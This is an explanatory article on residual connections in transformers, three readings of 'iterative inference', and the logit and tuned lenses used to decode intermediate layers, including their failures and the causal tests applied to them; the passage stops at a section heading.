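# Skip connections, the residual stream and iterative inference in transformers

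## Skip connections, the residual stream and three meanings of iterative inference

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer adds an update to that vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. A *skip connection*, or residual connection, carries the old vector past a layer unchanged, and the layer's output is then added to it.

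The residual stream vector has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so the step that converts the last vector into a prediction can also take an earlier one as input. Predictions made this way from the middle of the network often look like drafts of the final answer. This has led to a view of depth called *iterative inference*, in which the stream holds a best guess and successive layers improve it. People have used the term in at least three different senses, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

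### From tokens to a next-token distribution

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. One stack of layers, the encoder, processes the source sentence, and a second, the decoder, produces the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. GPT-3, the example used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), has 96 decoder layers.

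The computation starts with an embedding, a learned table that assigns a vector to each token in the vocabulary. This vector had 512 entries in the original base model and can have tens of thousands in large models. The original design added a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

Each layer then has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then takes dot products between the query at one position and the keys at others, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In a decoder, a mask restricts each position to itself and earlier positions, so the network cannot use the token it has to predict. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward network, works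 on each position separately. In the original model, it expanded the 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and projected the result back down to 512. Each part has its own skip connection, so each counts as a *block*, though Elhage and colleagues use "residual block" for the pair.

Layer normalization keeps a vector's entries in a workable range. It shifts and rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale.

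At the top of the network, a final matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the last vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

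### Adding instead of replacing

Let $h_l$ be the vector at one position before block $l$, and let $F_l$ be what the block computes from it. (An attention block also takes in the vectors at other positions, which the notation leaves out.) The update rule is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Substituting the rule into itself gives the last vector as a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}).$$

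A plain network has no skip connections and computes $h_{l+1} = F_l(h_l)$. Its final vector is $F_{L-1}(\dots F_1(F_0(h_0)))$, so an early layer's output reaches the end only after every later layer has transformed it. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains, for image networks, that if nonlinearities are ignored, a plain network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, while a residual network adds a sum of layer updates to its input. Each update still depends on the earlier ones, because $h_l$ contains them.

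The final vector equals the vector entering any block $l$ plus the updates from that block onwards. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) write a language model's output this way. Setting those updates to zero leaves a vector that the unembedding can decode. A method that decodes an intermediate vector into scores over the vocabulary is a *lens*, and the resulting distribution is a *latent prediction*. The structure of a plain network, without skip connections, gives no reason to expect sensible output from this shortcut, since the meaning of each coordinate may change at every layer.

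A transformer with no layers shows what the first latent prediction can contain. Elhage and colleagues consider this case, in which the unembedding directly follows the embedding. The model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full transformer has the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, as the $h_0$ term of the sum, and the blocks add their contributions to it.

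### Why networks acquired skip connections

Skip connections came in as a remedy for a training problem, with no theory of inference behind them. In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers that compute

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,(1 - T(x)),$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. At $T = 0$ the layer copies its input; at $T = 1$ it replaces it. The idea came from the LSTM, an older network for sequences that uses gates to preserve information over time. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits, they trained plain and highway networks of 10 to 100 layers with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and searched 40 random settings for each. The plain networks got markedly worse with depth and the highway networks did not.

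Later that year, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) removed the gates, leaving the sum $x + F(x)$. The work started from the observation that deeper networks had higher training error in practice than shallower ones. This was puzzling because adding layers that copy their input to a trained shallow network gives a deeper network that does exactly as well. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's validation error from 27.94% to 28.54%. With skip connections, which added no parameters, the same increase in depth lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

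Their explanation was that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to copy its input, whereas a residual block does so as soon as its weights go to zero. They doubted the more familiar explanation, that gradients vanish across many layers, because their plain networks used normalization and had gradients of healthy size. The 2016 paper nonetheless focused on the gradient. Differentiating the sum shows that the loss gradient at any early block equals the gradient at the top multiplied by (1 + a correction). The 1 means that one part of the gradient reaches every block undiminished.

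That derivation holds only if nothing changes the stream between additions. The 2015 network broke this condition by setting negative entries to zero after each sum. He and colleagues moved this operation inside the block, which made the sum exact between changes of vector size. They then trained a 1,001-layer network to a 4.62% error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

### Where the normalization sits

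Vaswani and colleagues took over the skip connection from the 2015 image network and placed one around every attention and feed-forward part. But they normalized after the addition, a design now known as *post-norm*:

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(h_l + F_l(h_l)).$$

BERT, a widely used text encoder of 2018, had the same arrangement, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes. The alternative, *pre-norm*, normalizes only what the block takes in:

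$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(\mathrm{LN}(h_l)).$$

*Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the post-norm and pre-norm designs. With a 6-layer encoder, they had similar scores on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, at 27.5 for post-norm and 27.1 for pre-norm. With 20 layers, the pre-norm system reached 28.9, while the post-norm system failed to train and the gradient in its lowest layers shrank almost to zero. This is consistent with the formulas for the gradient. In post-norm, the gradient passes through every normalization on the way down, so its formula contains a product with one factor per block, whereas pre-norm also gives the gradient a path around the normalizations.

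The placement also decides whether the picture of a running sum is literally true. Suppose, as a simplification, that normalization only divides a vector by its size, and let $s_l$ be that size after block $l$ has added its update. Unrolling the post-norm rule then gives

$$h_L = \frac{h_0}{s_0 s_1 \cdots s_{L-1}} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \frac{F_l(h_l)}{s_l s_{l+1} \cdots s_{L-1}}.$$

In a post-norm transformer, every later block rescales everything written before it, by an amount that varies with the input. Pre-norm doesn't rescale the sum between blocks. It needs one extra normalization after the last block because the sum can grow large, but that step divides all contributions by the same number and so preserves their proportions. Paulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether post-norm transformers fit the iterative inference picture.

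Post-norm has largely gone out of use, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes pre-norm as prevalent. Some models now also normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream; *Peri-LN* (2025) gives the openly available language models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples. This changes how large an update can be, but the stream is still a plain sum.

Hyper-connections, a newer design, replace the single sum with several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them between blocks. With unconstrained mixing, a vector no longer passes through unchanged when no block adds to it, and according to *mHC* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, training then becomes severely unstable. *mHC* therefore requires the mixing weights to be nonnegative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to sum to one. This keeps mixing from altering the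 total of the streams, so only the blocks' additions change that total, although mixing can still change each stream. *Motif 3* (August 2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a modified version with four streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly to designs with several.

### Many shallow networks, or one estimate improved in steps

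Researchers reported that they could delete almost any single layer from a trained residual network and lose very little accuracy. This was hard to reconcile with the usual account of depth, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer below, such as edges, then shapes, then objects.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, answered by expanding the update rule. For two blocks it reads

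$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big).$$

Information can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input to output. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks, and most of the gradient during training flows along even shorter routes. On this reading, a deep residual network resembles an ensemble of many shallow networks, and deleting a block removes half of the routes but leaves the other half intact.

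The analogy is loose, and Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The last term above does not split into a part for $h_0$ and a part for $F_0(h_0)$ unless $F_1$ is linear, so the members of the ensemble are not separate functions whose outputs one could average. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised the further difficulty of how a block can do its job on every route if it receives different input on each.

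Their own answer was that the input does not differ in kind. Blocks in the same stage (a run of blocks between two changes of vector size) all work on the same features. The first produces a rough estimate and the rest refine it. Formally, let $A_i$ be the value that feature $i$ is converging to, and $a_i^k$ its value after block $k$. The blocks preserve "feature identity" if, averaged over the data,

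$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Each block may be wrong about a particular image, but its errors average to zero across images. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that the updates must also average to zero. Greff and colleagues reproduce a visualization from other work that illustrates the claim. Of the nine image patches that most strongly activated one unit after the first block of a stage, three were light sources and six were shiny reflections. In later blocks of the same stage, eight of the nine were reflections, so the unit had become more selective for what looks like the same feature.

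They tested the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. In the first three stages, the average error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the early blocks underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because $A_i$ is unknown. If the output of the stage's last block is used in its place, the error must reach zero at the end whatever the blocks do. Even a series of independent random steps gets closer to its own endpoint, on average, with each step. The near-zero average error is more informative, though unbiased random steps would also produce it.

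One result from Greff and colleagues also points to a limit of pure addition. In a small language model, four residual layers reached a perplexity of 91.3, barely better than the 92.6 of a single plain layer (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Two gated highway layers reached 79.1. Greff and colleagues suggest that the task requires replacing some features outright while keeping others. A gate can do this directly, while a residual block has to add the negative of what is already there.

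Liao and Poggio (2016) had gone further some months earlier, in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. If every block has the same weights, the update rule becomes $h_{t+1} = h_t + F(h_t)$, and the network is a recurrent network that applies the same operation at every step. An ordinary residual network differs only in that the operation changes from step to step. They conjectured that deep residual networks work well because they approximate recurrent computation, and found that networks with shared weights kept most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

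In image networks of this type, Greff and colleagues let the level of abstraction jump where the vector size changes. Transformers have no such size changes, so these ideas do not carry over directly. Either all of a transformer's blocks refine the same representation, which is a much bolder claim than the original, or the representation changes at some point that the architecture does not mark.

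### The stream as shared memory

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a channel through which blocks communicate. The stream itself does no processing, and the blocks need not be estimating the same thing. A block "reads" by applying a linear projection to the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. In many models, an attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering. A block's output stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, like data in a computer's memory.

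Space in this memory is scarce. A feed-forward part typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the units that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues found that some units have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which hints that these units clear space. On this description, part of the stream at any moment may be a draft prediction of the next token, and the rest may be information that only a later block will use, so a block can do useful work without improving the draft.

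### Three readings of iterative inference

The *weak reading* is that latent predictions get closer to the final answer with depth, where "final answer" means the model's own output, right or wrong. Paulo and colleagues state it for language models when they describe each layer as an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token. A distance between latent prediction and output that stayed flat or rose over long stretches of the network, then collapsed in the last few blocks, would count against the weak reading. A poor lens could produce the same pattern, so the test depends on how well the lens decodes the intermediate states. Because the residual stream is a running sum, it must reach its final value by the last layer, so the useful evidence is how early and how steadily the predictions approach the output.

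On the *middle reading*, each update points in a direction that lowers the loss of the current prediction. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) proposed this version in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, arguing that training pushes each block's output against the gradient of the loss. A natural test is to measure the angle between each update and that gradient. Many blocks whose updates are perpendicular to the gradient, or point in a direction that raises the loss, would count against this reading. The middle reading can fail where the weak one holds. For example, when a model ends up confidently wrong, every step that brings the latent prediction closer to its final answer increases the loss.

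On the *strong reading*, successive blocks perform much the same operation, so one block applied repeatedly could replace several. This reading descends from Liao and Poggio's conjecture. Separate weights do not refute it, since different weights can compute similar functions. If running a block twice, or replacing its neighbour with a copy of it, ruins the prediction, that counts against the strong reading.

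The first of these claims does not imply the last. A guess can improve at every step even if the steps differ, as a toy case shows. Suppose a model has three blocks and four candidate tokens, A to D, which start with equal scores, and A is correct. The first block lowers the score of B by 5, the second does the same to C, and the third to D. The probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.98, and the loss falls from 1.39 to 1.10, 0.70 and 0.02. The latent predictions approach the final one at every step, and every update points in a direction that reduces the loss, so the weak and middle readings both hold. Yet applying the first block three times leaves A at 0.33, because B's probability is already near zero after the first pass and the scores of C and D have not changed. The three blocks can also be reordered without changing the final result, so tolerance to reordering, a popular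 kind of evidence, does not show that blocks do the same thing.

The strong reading doesn't guarantee the weak one either. If a block computes $F(h) = -2h$, the skip connection gives $h + F(h) = -h$, so repeating the block flips the sign of the stream each time and the stream never converges.

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, treat iterative inference as compatible with individual components having specialized roles, which is possible on the weak reading but hard to reconcile with the strong one. Studying transformers that make predictions from tables of data, they trained a single layer to run in a loop, and it matched a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. For language models, they cite earlier work in which repeating one layer of an ordinary trained network severely degraded its performance. The tests differed as well as the models, because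 the tabular layer learned its weights inside the loop, while the language model's layer was trained to run only once per pass.

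## Reading an intermediate layer as a guess about the next token

Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix of a pre-norm language model. Because the stream is a running sum, the model's final scores equal, for any layer $l$,

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big),$$

where each $F_j$ is a whole layer, attention and feed-forward part together. Setting all the later updates to zero gives the *logit lens* (a logit is a score before the softmax):

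$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l).$$

The method needs no training because it reuses two parts the model already has. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues give this derivation in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They trace the method to 2020, when its pseudonymous inventor tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the decoded distributions approached the final one more or less steadily.

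### What the skip connection guarantees

The residual stream has the same dimension at every layer, and later blocks only add to it. So $W_U h_l$ is the direct contribution of the stream at layer $l$ to the final scores, apart from the rescaling in the normalization.

The later updates may still be large and may change the ranking of the tokens. They also depend on $h_l$, so setting them to zero discards part of what the model computes from that vector.

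Addition also doesn't fix what each coordinate means. Suppose a block computes $F(h) = (R - I)h$, where $R$ is a rotation and $I$ is the identity. Then $h + F(h) = Rh$, so the block has rotated the whole stream. Small updates make this slower but still possible. An update a tenth as long as the stream can turn it by at most 5.7 degrees, but thirty such updates can turn it by 172 degrees. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the residual stream has no built-in set of coordinates. Each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

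### A toy case with three tokens

A small example has a two-dimensional stream, three tokens and no normalization. The unembedding assigns a direction to each token: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the stream. If the stream is (1, 0) before the last block, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last block then adds (−0.1, 0.2), the stream becomes (0.9, 0.2) and the probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The intermediate reading was close to the output, and the update moved some probability from A to B.

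With other updates the same lens misleads. The table shows this case and two more, each with a single block left to run.

| Stream before the last block | Logit lens reading (A, B, C) | Last update | Model's output (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | (1, −1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0, 2) | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |

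In the middle row, the model stores the evidence for A along the second coordinate and rotates the stream by 90 degrees at the end. The lens ranks B first, although the stream held everything needed to predict A. In the bottom row, suppose the last block adds (0, 2) on every input. The model's prediction depends on this constant, so a lens that omits it will always underrate B.

Normalization adds a smaller complication. The lens divides $h_l$ by its own size, whereas the model divides the full sum by its size. Changing the divisor doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it does change how confident the prediction looks. For example, doubling the scores 1, 0 and −1 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

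### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often failed on models released after GPT-2. It worked so poorly on GPT-Neo, a model family from the research group EleutherAI, that the lens's inventor proposed a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and the one being read. On a sample text, even this variant produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT.

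In more than half of the layers of the BLOOM and OPT models, the top-ranked token was often the input token itself. This may accurately reflect something in the stream, since the embedding $h_0$ is still part of the sum, but it isn't a guess about the next token. The lens doesn't distinguish information about the input token from a prediction of the next one.

They also measured a systematic bias. Let $q_l(v)$ be the probability that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $l$, averaged over a large body of text, and let $p(v)$ be the same average for the model's output. The lens is unbiased if $q_l(v) = p(v)$ for every token. This is a mild requirement, because a lens can be wrong about every sentence and still satisfy it. To measure departures from it, Belrose and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

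$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits, which corresponds to a typical ratio of 16 to 32 between the two averages. For comparison, the average outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits. (Pythia is another EleutherAI family, which researchers use to study how language models work.)

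Two properties of the stream help to explain these failures. First, a few coordinates have far higher variance than the rest, and they are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4. Normalization divides every coordinate by an overall size, so an outlier present in one layer but not another changes the scale of all the other coordinates. Second, the rest of the stream also changes between layers. Belrose and colleagues removed the two outliers and compared the covariance matrices of different layers (tables of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together). The matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased, often with a sharp change at the final layer, whose format the unembedding is trained to decode.

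### Why predictable bias rules out a reading as beliefs

The probability a rational agent assigns to a claim now must equal the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. If it expected to become more confident in the claim, it would already have reason to be more confident now. Successive readings would have to meet this condition to count as a rational agent's beliefs, revised as attention blocks bring in information from earlier words.

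Suppose the lens gives the word "the" an average probability of 2% at layer 10, and the final layer gives it 5%. Suppose also that "the" does come next 5% of the time. An agent whose beliefs matched the layer-10 readings would sell a ticket for 2 cents that pays a dollar whenever the next word is "the". Someone who bought one at every position would gain an average of 3 cents per ticket without looking at the text. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits inconsistent beliefs a Dutch book. Belrose and colleagues use this argument to show that a biased series of readings cannot be a series of rational updates.

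In the bottom row of the table above, the model's output is good and only the reading is wrong, because the lens leaves out a constant that the model always adds. The argument therefore doesn't show that the model is irrational. Removing the average bias isn't enough to make the readings rational beliefs, because a rational agent's revisions have to be unpredictable from everything it knows, including the text. A lens could pass the average test and still be predictably wrong after every comma, for example.

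### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced as a remedy, gives each layer a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ and applies them before decoding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

This map, a matrix followed by a constant shift, is called affine. The logit lens treats the later updates as zero. The vector replaces that zero, and the matrix converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. According to the documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software, the stream may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. In the toy case, a matrix that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) would correct the middle row, and $b = (0, 2)$ would correct the bottom one.

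The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's, averaged over ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big)\big].$$

Belrose and colleagues trained each lens to match the model's output rather than the token that actually came next, so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model had not learned. They also kept the model's own unembedding. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix $A_l$ has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 205 million. Each lens starts as the identity, so before training it is the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens,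 and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity in every model family tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. The tests covered models with up to 20 billion parameters but excluded one version of OPT because it uses post-norm. The tuned lens's perplexity curves also varied less across independently trained Pythia models.

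The format of the stream changes gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on one layer of Pythia 12B and applied it to another without further training. Between neighboring layers, the loss rose only modestly. It rose more where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike. The rank correlation between similarity and the rise in loss was −0.78, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Transfer was worse from a layer with the outlier coordinates to a layer without them than in the reverse direction.

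Lenses also carried over from Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. A lens trained only on LLaMA worked about as well on chat conversations as one trained on Vicuna. On general text, it was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens was. Chat training apparently left the format of the stream mostly intact.

### A causal test of the tuned lens

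A trained decoder can succeed by picking up correlations that play no part in the model's own computation. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream that most affects the lens's output. They erased a direction by replacing the stream's component along it with its average over the data, and measured how much the lens's distribution changed. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the most influential direction at right angles to those already found. To test the model itself, they erased each of these directions from its stream, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the output.

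At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Every direction tested had an effect of at least 0.002 bits on the model, even when it hardly affected the lens, so the model evidently uses some content that the lens does not.

A related experiment on Pythia 160M replaced the stream's content along the ten most influential directions with content from an unrelated text. It then tested whether the lens's distribution and the model's output shifted the same way, for instance whether the same tokens became more likely in both. The two shifts were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

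These experiments address the worry about spurious correlations on average, but they don't show that later layers act on a particular reading, such as "Paris" at layer 12 of one prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class both lenses as correlational in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks. They consider decoded tokens to be at most information recoverable from the stream, whether or not the model uses it.

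### Lenses on current models

Both lenses are still in use, on much larger models than those of 2023. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2025. They also tested a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the stream tends to influence present and later outputs. In about the first third of the network, no two of the three methods agreed, and none gave meaningful readings. The logit lens began to give useful readings roughly 62% of the way up, and in the last few layers all three methods converged on the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as very useful in practice despite its noise in early layers.

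The tuned lens came closest to the model's output at every depth, as expected from its training. But in the early layers, its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the particular sentence. It can still improve perplexity considerably, since a decoder that used only word frequencies would beat a noisy one. The same effect may partly explain the 2023 perplexity results, because perplexity alone doesn't show whether an improvement comes from a better reading of the text or a better constant.

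Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured the logit lens's accuracy on simple prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "The opposite of hot is", counting a reading as correct if the right answer ranked first among about 256,000 tokens. In the main model, Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds of prompt, and correct answers appeared rather suddenly between layers 18 and 24. In three larger open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was always in the last quarter of the network.

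Billa's results also show that the lens readings match the model's eventual output much more closely than they match the correct answer. On prompts that Gemma answered correctly, the lens found the right token in 47% to 95% of cases at the best layer, depending on the kind of prompt. On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, the figure was between 0% and 17%.

A tuned lens made the answers readable only 2 to 5 layers earlier. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the stream before decoding, and it reached 91% accuracy at layer 5 for sequences such as the days of the week. Billa concludes that the answers are already present there in a form that no affine map can read. But the network learned from the correct answers, and on the capital-city prompts it reached 100%, while Gemma got only 60.1% right. It may therefore have learned part of the task from its training data, a problem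 that Belrose and colleagues avoided by training on the model's outputs.

In other work the gain from tuning is larger. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer with layers numbered 0 to 11 completes a phrase about "the best of times" with "worst", using the lens to decode what single units write into the stream rather than the whole stream. Everything before layer 9 looked like noise with the logit lens, but the tuned lens showed a feed-forward unit at layer 3 already promoting "worst" and decoded one at layer 5 to "opposite".

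An early reading of this kind may mean either that the model has reached its answer by that layer, or that the stream contains clues from which a trained map can predict the answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues favor the second explanation for some of their own cases. On one multi-step question, the tuned lens gave the final answer from 38% of the way through the layers onward, and they suggest that it had picked up early signals about what kind of token would come next.

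Tuning hardly helps on images. Many models convert a picture into a series of vectors and feed them to a language model as if they were tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested tuned lenses on four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. This may be partly because the training set had only 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than in the original recipe. It is also unclear whether a model's next-token distribution in the middle of a picture is a sensible target.

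### Hewitt's objection

In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt disputes the common argument that the logit lens is justified because the residual stream is linear. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The last vector is a sum of all the updates, but the later updates are nonlinear functions of the earlier ones. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $l$ does not simply add $v$ to the last vector, because every block above layer $l$ receives a different input and computes a different update.

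The toy model can show how much this matters. Start from the stream (1, 0), and let one more block add

$$F(x, y) = \big(0,\ 10\max(0,\ y - 0.1)\big).$$

This block adds nothing, so A keeps its probability of 0.67. If we add (0, 0.2) to the stream before the block, the logit lens shows B's probability rising from 0.24 to 0.28. But the second coordinate is now above the block's threshold of 0.1, so the block adds (0, 1), and B's final probability is 0.52, higher than A's. The lens got the direction of the change right but badly underestimated its size. With a different block, it could have got the direction wrong too.

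Hewitt adds that the output of a network without skip connections can also count as a linear combination of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others. If linearity in this sense validated the logit lens, it would validate it for every neural network.

In a residual network, by comparison, the skip connection gives an intermediate layer's output a weight of one instead of zero, so the output reaches the unembedding and the logit lens computes its direct effect on the scores. The output also has indirect effects through later blocks, which may reinforce the direct effect or overwhelm it. The architecture doesn't determine which happens, so only measurement can tell. Hewitt likewise asks that people judge these methods by their results.

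He also suggests why the results might be good. Skip connections very likely make it easier for training to learn functions that use the additive flow of information. If an early block writes its evidence for a token in the direction that the unembedding already associates with that token, the evidence counts immediately, and no later block has to translate it. Training would then favor a shared format without enforcing one. The measurements fit this account for the upper part of the network, where the lenses agree and neighboring layers can share a translation, but they give it little support in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The unembedding is a special case because the final scores are exactly linear in the last normalized vector.

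### What a successful reading establishes

When the logit lens ranks a token first, the residual stream at that layer directly favors that token. This follows from the arithmetic, without assuming anything about what the model is doing, but later layers can reverse the ranking. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a token that ranks highest at layer 10 and is then overwritten. It also warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

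Conversely, a correct answer can be readable in the middle of the network but never appear in the output. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined questions that language models got wrong, using five sizes of Qwen3-Base, an open model family released in 2025, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The logit lens could still recover the answer in 26.8% to 33.4% of the failures, and a tuned decoder could in 33.6% to 40.7%. A control with randomized labels succeeded in 11.5% to 13.5%, so chance accounts for a good part of these recoveries but not all of them. In such cases, the middle of the network contains usable evidence for the correct answer, but the later layers don't use it.

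A successful tuned lens shows that an affine map fitted to other text can predict the target from the stream at that layer, so what it reveals about the model depends on the target. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models, including members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, long strings of letters generated by random processes whose true next-letter probabilities they knew. They trained tuned lenses to predict those probabilities instead of the models' outputs. For most combinations of model and process, the lens's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. In those cases the stream contained the information the lens used, but the lens's prediction cannot be the model's guess.

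A failed reading establishes less than a successful one. The logit lens produced nothing useful from most layers of BLOOM, but the tuned lens decoded the same layers much better. An unreadable layer may hold the answer in rotated coordinates, hold it in a form that no affine map can extract, or not hold it at all.

The tuned lens suits the weak reading of iterative inference because it is trained to match the model's own final prediction. But the lens's constant $b_l$ means that even a layer with no information about the text can score fairly well. A fair baseline is the model's average output distribution, which ignores the text. Only accuracy above this baseline shows that the layer holds a guess about this particular next token.

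## How the guess changes from the first layer to the last

Decoding the residual stream after every layer gives a series of latent predictions, which Belrose and colleagues call the prediction trajectory. In their tests, the average perplexity of the tuned lens fell from each layer to the next. On a single input, however, the top-ranked token may change several times, and on some inputs the predictions get worse before the last layer.

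### Frequent tokens first

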